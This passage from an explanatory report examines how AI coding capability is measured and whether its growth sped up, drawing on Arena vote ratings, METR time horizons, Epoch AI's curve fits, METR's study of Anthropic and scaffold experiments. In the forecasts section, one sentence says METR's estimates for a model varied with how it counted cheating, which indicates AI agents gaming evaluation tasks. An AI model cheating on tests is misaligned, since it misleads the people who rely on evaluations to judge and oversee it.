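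Researchers can estimate several abilities at once if they have enough results. Epoch AI has built one separate index for mathematics and another from WeirdML, a coding test that allows five submissions and no outside tools. Progress on WeirdML followed a different course from the ECI. Ai2's *BenchMIRT*, released in September 2026, analyzes individual questions to identify which capabilities a benchmark measures.

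Jo and Wilson describe models that treat capability as a list of skills and differ in how those skills combine. Some tasks require every skill on the list, while others need only one of several. Fixing a bug in a large project is probably closer to the first, since an agent that writes excellent code but cannot find the right file will fail. In a single score, strength in one area offsets weakness in another, so a high ECI does not rule out a weakness that would stop an agent from finishing the job.

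## Ratings based on human votes between models

Chatbot Arena, a website that opened in 2023, lets anyone type in a request and shows answers from two models without naming them. The user votes for the better answer or declares a tie. Unlike benchmarks, time horizons and the ECI, this method does not depend on tasks that someone has written in advance and knows how to score. The platform was later renamed LMArena and is now called Arena.

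In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited about two million of these contests between 243 models from 42 providers. They describe the site as the default way to compare generative models and say it greatly influences the press, the industry and academic research.

### From votes to ratings

A simple count of wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena therefore fits a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model i a strength π and predicts the outcome of a vote from the two strengths:

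$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i+\pi_j}=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_i-R_j)/400}}$$

R is the published rating, with π = 10^(R/400). The 400 comes from the Elo system in chess, which is why people still speak of "Elo scores". Chess ratings change after every game, but Arena fits all the votes together. *Does style matter?* (2024), by LMSYS, the group that then ran the site, describes the fit as a logistic regression, which finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable.

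If one model leads another by 100 points, the formula gives 1/(1 + 10^(−0.25)), so the leader should win about 64% of the time. A lead of 200 points corresponds to 76%, and 600 points to 97%.

The rating model can also rank two systems that voters never compared directly. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, the odds at each step are about 1.78 to 1. Multiplying them gives 3.16 to 1, so A should beat C 76% of the time. Real votes may not follow this rule, because A might beat B on poetry but lose to C on code.

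### Rivals and generations

Human votes are good evidence for comparing two models released within a few months of each other. The same people judge both models on the same mix of requests, often side by side, and thousands of votes make the margin of error small.

Comparing a model from 2023 with one from 2025 is harder. Like the ECI, the rating scale has no natural zero, so a rating of 1,300 doesn't represent any particular level of skill. Ratings from different years' leaderboards are comparable only if someone has put them on a common scale.

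Direct contests between distant generations don't solve the problem either. If the newer model won every vote, the best-fitting rating gap would be infinite. Even if it won 97% of votes, the estimated gap would depend on the few votes it lost. A 97% win rate corresponds to a gap of 604 points and a 99% win rate to 798, so a few careless votes could move the estimate by nearly 200 points.

Arena links older and newer models through the models in between, which works only if conditions stay the same. They have changed. Singh and colleagues found that the share of requests in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, while mathematics, coding and longer conversations also became more common. Meanwhile, 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in contests, though Arena officially listed only 47 as retired, so an old model's rating is based on the requests people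 made when it was active.

Singh and colleagues simulated the effect of withdrawing a model, using four models and two types of task. One model beat another 90% of the time on the first type but 20% of the time on the second. Most of the early contests used the first type, and later ones shifted to the second. When the researchers withdrew one model halfway through, all four ended up in the wrong order.

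Voters may also fail to notice improvements, and an overall rating can understate the ones they do notice. If two models do equally well on 80% of requests, and the newer one wins 90% of votes on the remaining, harder 20%, its overall win rate is 58%, which gives it a rating lead of 56 points. On the hard requests alone, it would lead by about 380 points. Many programmers would care most about those requests, but the overall rating mostly reflects the easy ones.

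A large difference in capability can look small in votes. In Gringras and Salahshoor's audit of research papers, the median gap between the models that papers tested and the best available was about 10 ECI points. Measured in Arena ratings, on a slightly smaller set of papers, the gap was 94 points, at which voters would still prefer the weaker model 37% of the time.

*Style Over Substance* (2025) reports that judges rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Asking for separate ratings on several dimensions made language models better judges, particularly of accuracy, but did not significantly improve crowd workers' judgments.

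### Length and formatting

In August 2024, GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, shared sixth place with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This didn't match many users' experience, and LMSYS suspected that the answers' style was part of the reason. It added four variables to its regression: the differences between the answers in length and in number of headings, lists and bold passages. LMSYS could then attribute some of a model's wins to style.

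LMSYS measured each difference relative to the total. Lengths of 500 and 520 tokens (word fragments), for example, differ by 20 out of 1,020, or 0.02, while lengths of 20 and 40 differ by 0.33. It then normalised the four features to make them comparable. Length had a coefficient of 0.249, and none of the others exceeded 0.031. If this put each feature in units of its standard deviation, as is usual, being longer by one standard deviation was worth about 43 rating points.

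| Model | Rank on raw votes | Rank after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 |

The correction may go too far. LMSYS points out that an answer that explains its reasoning is longer and may also be better, and the regression can't separate the effect of length from the effect of quality. The same problem arises with code, since a complete program is longer than a fragment.

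Style can also affect the trend in ratings, because it changes over time. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* observes that recent models seem more emotionally expressive than earlier ones, and extends the style correction to emoji and tone. Without this correction, part of a new model's lead could come from friendliness. According to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, the company's rival voting leaderboard also corrects for loading time, since people may prefer the answer that arrives first.

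### Private tests and the dispute over them

Singh and colleagues published their audit in April 2025. Their main charge is that some companies could privately test many versions of a model on the site and publish only one score. They counted 27 private versions from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google between January and March.

Picking the highest of several noisy ratings inflates the score, as can happen when the ECI uses a model's best result. To show how much ratings vary by chance, the researchers entered the same model twice without telling the organisers. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two versions of a larger model, both finalists by internal measures, scored 1059 and 1097. They also simulated the gain from picking the best of several versions, but put it at about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about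 50 for 20 in another.

Arena replied that the simulation's result depends on a spread the researchers chose arbitrarily. Arena estimated that 50 private tests with 3,000 votes would add about 11 points, and that the gain would vanish as new votes came in. It also noted that the two identical copies' margins of error overlap.

The copies' margins do overlap, but that doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that can choose between two noisy scores will choose the higher one. If those margins of roughly 21 points are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical models would on average score about 21 points too high. The same calculation for 50 models with 3,000 votes each gives about 14 points, close to Arena's figure. So luck alone probably adds a few tens of points at most, and less once the model has collected new votes.

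Anything larger has to come from real differences between the versions. Arena considers this a benefit because its site helps companies find their best model. But the winner is the version that Arena's voters like best, which may not be the one that writes the best code. Willison complained that Arena's first public response skipped over the cherry-picking, which he found the most interesting point in the paper. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models, and Arena was defending its product.

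The audit also found that companies received very unequal amounts of data from the site's contests. Google received an estimated 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 41 fully open-source models together received 8.9%. Arena countered that open models account for 40.9%. Most of this disagreement is about which models count as open, because Singh and colleagues separately attribute 29.7% to models whose weights are public but which are not fully open source. Adding that to the 8.9% gives 38.6%.

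Data from Arena contests can help a company tune a model to the site. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model, with 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples drawn from Arena contests. The versions won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time against a fixed opponent on 500 Arena-style requests. They scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9% on MMLU, a general knowledge test, so the gain did not carry over. Arena objects that a language model, not people, judged the 500 contests. The experiment therefore shows that tuning is possible in principle, but not how many points it adds on the site.

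Arena promised to mark retired models. If a company tests more than 10 versions at once, Arena will also label the published score "provisional" until it has collected 2,000 new votes. The new votes should remove most of the luck from the score, but not the effect of tuning models for the leaderboard. That tuning could exaggerate progress since 2023 if companies have put more effort into it as the leaderboard gained influence.

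### Arenas for code

The same method works for code. In a web development arena, a user describes a page or a small application, two anonymous models build it, and the user tries both before voting. Copilot Arena collects votes inside a code editor, where programmers choose between two suggested completions. RepoChat Arena covers questions about an existing code repository. Singh and colleagues didn't count private versions on the coding leaderboards, so the practice may be more common than they reported.

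Votes on a working page capture qualities that tests written in advance often miss, such as whether the layout is pleasant or whether the model understood a vague request. But voters see only what appears on the screen, so they can't distinguish between two identical-looking sign-up forms when one stores passwords unencrypted. SWE-Llama's failed repair to Sphinx would probably also have won votes.

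A finished page is also weak evidence of autonomy. The model starts from nothing, so it has no existing code to understand or damage. The person who asked for the page checks it within minutes, so the test doesn't show whether the model would have noticed its own mistakes over several hours. The main Arena limits requests to 12,000 characters, or about 300 lines of code at 40 characters a line, which is a tiny fraction of a typical SWE-bench project.

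Even a complete and accurate record of votes couldn't show how capable a model is in absolute terms. A model that wins 90% of its contests may produce excellent software, or its rivals' pages may crash more often.

### Agreement with benchmark scores

Ratings based on human votes still largely match benchmark results. Gringras and Salahshoor compared Arena ratings with the ECI for 53 models and found a correlation of 0.93, with a 95% interval from 0.89 to 0.96. Voters' preferences for long or friendly answers therefore haven't outweighed the differences in capability.

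*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), a study of which tasks models prefer, found weaker agreement. It compared its measure of capability, the Artificial Analysis index, with six alternatives for 20 models. Arena ratings had the lowest rank correlation with the index of the six, at 0.75. Even the models' release dates agreed with the index at least as well.

A rank correlation depends only on the order of the models, so the comparable figure from Gringras and Salahshoor is 0.92, not 0.93. The remaining difference between 0.75 and 0.92 may not mean much, because a rank correlation of 0.75 across only 20 models has a 95% interval from roughly 0.46 to 0.90, and the two comparisons used different models and indices.

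A correlation of 0.93 still leaves room for many disagreements about order. It comes largely from pairs that nobody would confuse, such as a small model from 2023 and a leading one from 2026. Suppose the ECI scores of the 53 models have a standard deviation of 10 points and both measures follow a bell curve. The chance that votes reverse the ECI's order then depends heavily on how far apart two models are:

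| Gap on the ECI | Chance that votes give the opposite order |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 36% |
| 5 points | 18% |
| 10 points | 3% |
| 20 points | About 0.01% |

Votes and benchmarks could easily put different models first, even with an overall correlation of 0.93, because the leading models are often only a few ECI points apart. Such a reversal wouldn't show which measure is wrong.

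## Testing whether capability growth sped up

The models of late 2025 rank far above GPT-4 by time horizon, ECI and human votes, but that doesn't show whether improvement sped up. Many accounts address that question with a single doubling time (how long the time horizon takes to double), which changes a great deal depending on the dates chosen.

### Doubling times and their windows

The simplest calculation needs only two models. If the horizon grows from h₁ to h₂ over T days, the doubling time is

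$$d=\frac{T}{\log_2(h_2/h_1)}$$

GPT-4 has a horizon of 3.5 minutes on METR's revised suite. Claude Opus 4.5, released 986 days later, has a horizon of 320 minutes. That is about 6.5 doublings, or one every 151 days.

This method ignores every model between the two endpoints, so an error in either endpoint directly affects the result. If both true values lay at the edges of METR's intervals, the doubling time could be as short as 112 days or as long as 213. That range is too wide, because both estimates would have to be badly wrong in opposite directions. METR's March 2026 correction has a smaller effect, since reducing Opus 4.5's horizon by the full 20% gives a doubling time of 159 days.

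METR instead plots the logarithm of models' time horizons against their release dates and fits a straight line. In January 2026, it fitted lines from three starting years and got three quite different growth rates.

| Window | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, endpoints only | 151 days | 5.3 times |
| METR's fit since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| METR's fit since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
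| METR's fit since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

None of these fits is a mistake. Starting later gives a faster rate because it leaves out the slower years, but it also leaves out models, so noise in the remaining results affects the fit more. Four models from 2025 show how large this effect can be. The horizon doubled in 50 days from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to o3, then grew at a rate of one doubling every 137 days from o3 to GPT-5 and one every 188 days from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5. Taken literally, these figures would mean that growth slowed sharply during 2025, a year that METR's fastest fit covers.

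Growth estimates also depend on the tasks used. METR did not re-estimate any model from before 2023 on the revised suite, so it warns against comparing the old and new growth rates over the whole period. In August 2025, Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, used the original tasks and put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, against 210 historically. He concluded that progress was perhaps 50% faster than before. Five months later, METR's fit for roughly the same two years gave a doubling time of 89 days. The revised suite, a few more models and a different way of dividing the period were enough to change the estimate, without a similarly large change in AI progress during those five months.

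Errors in the human times seem to matter less here. ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in those times through the calculation and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. For the fit since 2023, 10% would be about 13 days, much less than the difference between the windows. This check did not cover the possibility that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. That would make the long tasks look shorter than they are, which would lower the measured horizons of the newest models and hide some of the growth.

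Kinniment and colleagues give a doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days) in METR's November 2026 update, or a tenfold increase per year. The difference from the 89-day figure is not evidence of a slowdown, because the longer tasks in the new suite change the horizons, and a fit that starts in a different year would give a different rate even on the same tasks.

### A slow start after GPT-4

Capability growth was uneven between 2023 and 2025. GPT-4 scores 125.8 on the ECI, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released fifteen months later, scores 130, a gain of about 4 points, or 3.3 a year. Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scores another 24 points higher, a gain of about 17 a year.

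The time horizon followed a similar course. On METR's original suite, it rose from 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 to 9.2 minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024, a doubling time of about 18 months. From GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5, it doubled every 113 days. The 151-day figure averages the slow and fast periods, so it is close to the actual pace for hardly any of the time it covers.

ECI scores appear to have jumped and then climbed faster than before. OpenAI's first small reasoning model, o1-mini, scored 136.6 in September 2024, nearly 7 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had come out less than three months earlier. From o1-mini to Gemini 3 Pro, scores rose about 15 points a year.

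Epoch AI, in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, estimates that the best ECI score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. That implies roughly 8 points a year before the break, well above the 3.3 calculated from the two endpoints. Counting from GPT-4 probably exaggerates the speedup, because a model far ahead of its time makes later progress look slow. A line fitted through several models depends less on any one of them.

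### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

Even an obvious bend in the capability trend can be noise. A curve with more parameters than a straight line will always fit past data at least as well, so a close fit doesn't prove that growth sped up. Epoch AI therefore tested how well different curves predicted the capability of models it left out of the fitting.

It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from the coding test WeirdML. It fitted eight curves to each measure, where y is capability and t is time in years.

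| Curve | Formula | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | $a+bt$ | A constant rate |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | Reasoning models have their own level and rate |
| Broken line | A line with at most one bend | The rate may change once |
| Log-augmented line | $a+t(b+c\ln t)$ | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | $a+bt+ct^2$ | The rate itself rises steadily |
| Power law | $a+b(t+t_0)^p$, with p above 1 | The rate rises as a power of time |
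| Exponential | $a+be^{ct}$ | The rate grows in proportion to itself |
| Hyperbola | $a+b/(t_0-t)$ | Capability becomes infinite at the date t₀ |

The METR measure is a logarithm, so a straight line on it means the number of minutes is growing exponentially. Acceleration on this measure means the doubling time is shrinking.

Epoch AI first fits each curve to only the early models, which for the ECI are those released up to June 2024. It predicts the later models and records the errors, then adds one more observation and repeats the process. It decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their errors on models released in the six months after each cutoff. It also ran the whole test on four versions of the data. One version fills in the days between releases, because otherwise companies that release models more often can appear to progress faster.

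Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across those three, the reasoning split predicted best. It gave reasoning models a one-off jump and a trend about two to three times as steep as that of other models. WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. Epoch AI suggests this is because companies have not been training models to work within WeirdML's tight limits on submissions and tools. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it might have missed an acceleration.

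The four measures are not independent, so agreement among three of them is weaker evidence than it sounds. They cover many of the same models, and mathematics tests feed into both the ECI and the mathematics index. Fitting a separate line to reasoning models also benefits from hindsight, because nobody forecasting in early 2024 could have drawn a line for a type of model that did not exist yet. Still, a curve that fit only noise should have done badly on the held-back models, and a constant rate did worse than several accelerating curves on three measures. This is good evidence for some acceleration but weak evidence for any particular curve, and Epoch AI itself says it can't pin down a precise rate.

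The link to reasoning models is plausible but not certain. Epoch AI points out that within the same few months, companies gave models more computing power per answer, used reinforcement learning more heavily, and began to train models that write out their reasoning. The break in its other estimate, April 2024, also comes five months before the first reasoning model. On METR's original tasks, the horizon had already tripled between GPT-4o and the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, neither of which is a reasoning model, although in that range extra minutes are a poor measure of extra difficulty.

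OpenAI has since published data that also support the link. The data show how well its models predict text after pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, before any training on reasoning. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi notes that this changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. If so, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later phases of training and the move to reasoning models, with the larger GPT-4.5 as an exception. The comparison is a little unreliable because models can split text into units differently, and OpenAI acknowledges that it tested them on a small amount of text.

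Epoch AI's finding may also not extend far beyond code and mathematics, where software can check the answers. Capability growth may not have sped up at all on work that is harder to grade.

### METR's study of Anthropic

Evidence of a second acceleration, after the end of 2025, comes from one company, Anthropic. It let METR examine its internal data and interview its staff for 11 weeks, and METR published the result on 5 November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the earlier period runs from March 2024 to October 2025, and METR thinks the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

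This 1.9 and Epoch AI's 90% come from different comparisons, though they look similar. Epoch AI compares the best models from any company before and after April 2024. METR compares Anthropic's models before and after October 2025, so most of its slow period falls within Epoch AI's fast one. Multiplying the two figures would be wrong because the indices weight tasks differently.

The result depends on models the public can't use. Anthropic's earlier estimate, in the documentation for its model Haiku 5.5, was 1.7. METR's is higher because it includes newer internal models, the last of which finished training in September or October. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the results for released models alone could also be explained by a one-time jump with Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate.

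Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to a notice in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to put it together. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defends the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but says the details are commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster.

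METR has some independence. It is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies, though they give it access to models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. It also contradicted Anthropic, its host, by concluding that the company's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration. That makes the 1.9 figure more credible than a company's press release, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement.

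According to Infobae, METR gives two further reasons for doubt. The index measures tasks that are easy to verify, so it may overstate the real improvement. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace look like a speed-up. Suppose an index normally rises by 15 points a year, slows to 10 points a year for a while, and then rises by 19. Its growth is now 1.9 times as fast as in the slow period, but only about 1.3 times its normal pace. The ECI provides some evidence against the second reason, since the very slow stretch after GPT-4 was mostly over by the time METR's baseline begins.

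### AI assistance, spending and catching up

METR attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but stresses that this share is uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

Anthropic's staff reported a much larger effect in informal polls, where users of its best internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats this as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought, and a faster researcher doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor. Todd is also sceptical of an earlier poll, in which the average estimate for Mythos was 4 times, and cites Greenblatt's estimate that the true gain in labour productivity was about 1.6 times. Research also depends on computing power for experiments, which faster researchers don't add.

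In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam gives two other explanations. One is that Anthropic was catching up. No Claude model set a main ECI record between September 2024 and November 2025, and a company can copy methods that already work elsewhere faster than it can invent them.

The ECI can be used to estimate how much catching up with a competitor could have raised Anthropic's rate of improvement. Anthropic's models gained about 14 points a year between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which was then about 4 points behind Gemini 3 Pro. If Anthropic had kept that pace for another year and also closed the gap, it would have gained 18 points, or 1.3 times its usual rate. That reaches the bottom of METR's range but is below 1.9. The estimate is rough because it assumes that Anthropic caught up but did not pull ahead, and because it uses Epoch AI's index rather than Anthropic's.

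The other explanation is faster growth in spending and other inputs. Naam reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that this appears to explain much of the acceleration, though their analysis doesn't establish how much came from AI. Their finding doesn't necessarily contradict METR, which ruled out only one input, training compute. The spending explanation also overlaps with the one based on AI assistance, because that assistance is expensive. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) values its median researcher's use of agents in October at $2,400 a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. One study could count this use as spending while another counts it as help from AI.

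### Forecasts with dates on them

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR forecast the longest 50% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. She explains her reasoning in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. The best model had a horizon of about five hours, and horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, so continuing that trend would give somewhat under 20 hours. Because the recent trend might be faster, she raised her median to 24 hours. She gave a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

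A month later, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. This was double the estimate for GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, and it accounted for about half of the doublings Cotra had expected for the whole year. Lee cautions that the apparent acceleration may be a statistical artefact. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. Measured from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, the low end would mean no progress in ten weeks, and the high end would mean a doubling every 20 days.

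Each of METR's January fits would have given Cotra a different forecast. If one starts from Claude Opus 4.5 and extends each to the end of 2026, they give these horizons:

| Fit | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 22 hours |
| Since 2023 | 45 hours |
| Since 2024 | 122 hours |

Cotra's median was therefore close to the slowest fit, and her 80th percentile was below the middle one. Her low estimate of 15 hours was out of date by May, when METR put Mythos at around 16. The final result is harder to judge. In June, METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 to more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted cheating. Second-hand reports in November described tasks that take a person a working week, which would be near her 80th percentile if they referred to a 50% success rate. Her forecast was probably too low, as she acknowledges in her title, but METR's suite was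 no longer precise enough to measure by how much.

*AI 2027* was wrong in the opposite direction, at least at first. The scenario, published by the AI Futures Project in spring 2025, describes a rapid take-off driven by AI that automates AI research. After GPT-5 came out that August, Aaron Staley pointed out in a forum thread, *tdko's Shortform* (2025), that the scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the month, when the best was about 75%. The best score was still only 80.9% in February 2026. Faulty tasks in the benchmark may explain part of the miss by keeping honest scores below 85%.

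Another user in the thread read the scenario's steepest curve as predicting an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5 had reached 25 minutes, up from 20 for o3, and Claude Opus 4.5 later reached 27, so the curve was about nine times too high. Yet Naam puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, from early 2026, at four hours, which means the predicted level arrived only a few months late. The forecast looks much worse when judged by level than by date because fast growth can close a large gap in a few months.

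Naam himself argues that neither the benchmark nor the scenario describes work inside AI companies. By his reckoning, *AI 2027* predicted that models would by now complete tasks that take several months, but they succeed 80% of the time only on real research tasks that take about 16 minutes at OpenAI or 9 at Google. He adds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend implies.

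OpenAI's data look better at other success rates. From March to October 2026, its agents' estimated success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If METR's type of curve is drawn through each month's two figures, with tasks placed at the middle of their ranges on a logarithmic scale, the 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling roughly every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from 13 minutes to 16. Each curve rests on just two points, and the 80% values lie far below the shortest tasks used, but the slow growth at 80% agrees with Naam's result. The models apparently got much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones, so a forecaster could find either fast or slow growth in the same records.

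### From a fitted trend to a forecast

Curves score well on Epoch AI's test if they predict the next six months accurately, and the test doesn't cover predictions more than twelve months ahead. Very different curves give similar predictions over such short periods, which is why several of them did well. Over longer periods their predictions diverge, because the straight line keeps rising at a constant rate while the hyperbola reaches infinity on a particular date, which no real quantity can do.

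Small differences in the growth rate add up quickly even if the curve keeps its shape, as Zvi notes about such forecasts in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Extended to the end of 2027, METR's slowest fit from January gives a horizon of 80 hours (two weeks of full-time work), and its fastest gives about 2,100 hours (a year of full-time work). Both fits come from the same organisation and use the same tasks and largely the same models.

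Choosing between them requires a view on what has driven the growth and whether it can continue. The forum post *METR Time Horizons*, written after METR's January update, considers what would follow if the fast growth of 2024 and 2025 was an aberration. Reinforcement learning might have brought a large one-time gain, after which horizons would return to doubling every seven months. Two years of doubling every three and a half months would still leave horizons about ten times longer than the old trend would have, or two years ahead of it. Growth could also slow if, as the philosopher Toby Ord argues, recent gains came mainly from using more computing power on each answer, since companies can't keep increasing that spending at the same rate.

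In this version, the trend fits past data very well, but extrapolating it still fails. If AI assistance caused the speed-up, as METR believes it did at Anthropic, the extrapolation could instead be too low, because better models would help build their successors faster. METR saw no sign of a major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion. Its view of the possible obstacles changed several times while it was at Anthropic.

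## Separating better models from better tools and larger budgets

A steep trend in capability doesn't show that better models enabled autonomous coding. Between 2023 and 2025, programmers also built better scaffolds, agents used far more computing power on each task, and the price of a given level of capability fell. Any of these changes could have made it worthwhile to hand a whole task to a model.

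*Understanding AI Benchmarks*, a blog guide to reading model announcements, treats a benchmark score as the joint result of the model, its settings, the scaffold and the scoring. To separate their effects, researchers have to change one and hold the others constant. If better scaffolds explain most of the improvement in scores, an old model should improve greatly in a new scaffold, and different models should score about the same in any one scaffold. If better models explain most of it, the opposite should happen. If higher spending explains most of it, a weak model with a large budget should catch up with a strong one. Lower prices can't raise a model's chance of success in a single attempt, but they determine whether an attempt costs less than a programmer's time and how many attempts a user can afford.

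### The same model in different scaffolds

In the first experiments, changing the scaffold produced large gains. GPT-4 Turbo's score on the original SWE-bench rose nearly tenfold, to 12.5%, when the model worked inside SWE-agent instead of giving a single reply.

GPT-4o achieved a similar result without an open-ended loop, solving 16% of the same benchmark with Agentless, which follows a fixed sequence of steps. The two results don't show which scaffold is better, because GPT-4o is a newer model than GPT-4 Turbo. But they suggest that a 2024 model could do this work without choosing its own next step. A programmer chose Agentless's steps in advance, so its scores are evidence of automation more than of an agent's independence.

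In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models on 350 tasks from two descendants of SWE-bench. Running in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold, the model GLM 5.1 had a success rate of 19.3% when it had to write out its patch as text. The rate rose to 71.2% when the model edited the files directly and the benchmark software identified the changes.

That jump has little to do with programming skill. In the first version, the scoring software couldn't apply 69.1% of the patches, typically because of a wrong line number or a missing line break. Of the patches that did apply, about 62% solved the task, compared with about 72% in the second version. Claude 2 had the same trouble in 2023. Some of the progress since then may come from no longer requiring models to work out line numbers.

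Zheng and colleagues then compared seven scaffolds with the same instructions, a one-hour limit and no internet access. GenericAgent did worst and Hermes Agent did best with all three models.

| Model | GenericAgent | OpenClaw | Hermes Agent | Gap between worst and best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6-flash | 38.5% | 60.9% | 62.8% | 24.3 points |
| GLM 5.1 | 62.9% | 71.2% | 73.1% | 10.2 points |
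| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 71.5% | 79.8% | 81.7% | 10.2 points |

The weakest model depended most on its scaffold, as one would expect if a good scaffold mainly prevents mistakes that stronger models don't make. If the same pattern held for earlier models, scaffolds mattered more in 2024 than they do now.

### New models in the same scaffold

To compare models on the same scaffold, researchers need one simple enough not to favour any of them. The SWE-bench maintainers use mini-SWE-agent for this. Terminal-Bench has its own deliberately simple agent, Terminus, because some products, such as Claude Code, don't work with every company's models.

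In the SWE-bench Pro tests on start-ups' private code, GPT-5 solved about four times as many tasks as GPT-4o. Deng and colleagues used the same scaffold for both models, so the scaffold can't explain the difference.

Model comparisons can go wrong even in a fixed scaffold. Zheng and colleagues found that some of their task environments still contained the project's later history, including the official fix. When they removed it, the success rate of Claude Opus 4.7 in OpenClaw fell by 8 percentage points and that of Qwen 3.6-flash by 2. Part of Opus 4.7's lead had therefore come from answers left in the environment.

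In February, METR (2026) tested whether its time horizons were too low because it had measured them with plain scaffolds instead of commercial products. One of its scaffolds, ReAct, is a loop in which the agent acts, sees the result and acts again. The other, Triframe, has one sub-agent give advice, several propose actions and several more rate the proposals. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, then compared the results with its existing measurements.

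Neither Claude Code nor Codex did significantly better than the scaffold it was compared with. When METR resampled its data, Claude Code gave Opus 4.5 a longer time horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Earlier trials with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max hadn't shown major gains either.

The products may have been at a disadvantage because their makers designed them for a user who checks in occasionally. GPT-5 ended many of its Codex runs by offering further help, although no user was there to reply. In one Claude Code run, Opus 4.5 reached the last step of a four-step plan, found that its solution was poor and submitted it anyway. A user might have told it to try something else.

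This is fairly good evidence that the long horizons of late 2025 didn't depend on elaborate products. But METR's chart as a whole isn't a fixed-scaffold test. METR developed Triframe for o1-preview, and its preliminary results suggest that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct and GPT-5 does better in Triframe. The intervals around individual horizons are also so wide that a moderate difference between scaffolds could go undetected.

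### Crossing models with scaffolds

A larger design runs every model in every scaffold, so that researchers can calculate how much of the variation in scores is associated with the model and how much with the scaffold. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) did this in November with 12 models, five scaffolds and three effort levels, in 53,100 runs, although one model did not run in one of the scaffolds. Its 100 tasks are everyday chores, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records, not programming. Several of the researchers help maintain OpenClaw, one of the five scaffolds.

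Among the 11 models that were tested in every setting, the choice of model accounted for almost all of the variation, but it accounted for less among models of similar strength. The first two rows below use figures from Koc and colleagues, and the other two come from applying the same kind of analysis to the published success rates.

| Scores compared | Due to model | Due to scaffold | Due to particular pairings and chance |
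|---|---|---|---|
| ShellBench, 11 models | 95.7% | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| ShellBench, five best models | 65.6% | 16.5% | 17.9% |
| ShellBench, four best models | 15% | 47% | 39% |
| Claw-SWE-Bench, three models | 77% | 18% | 5% |

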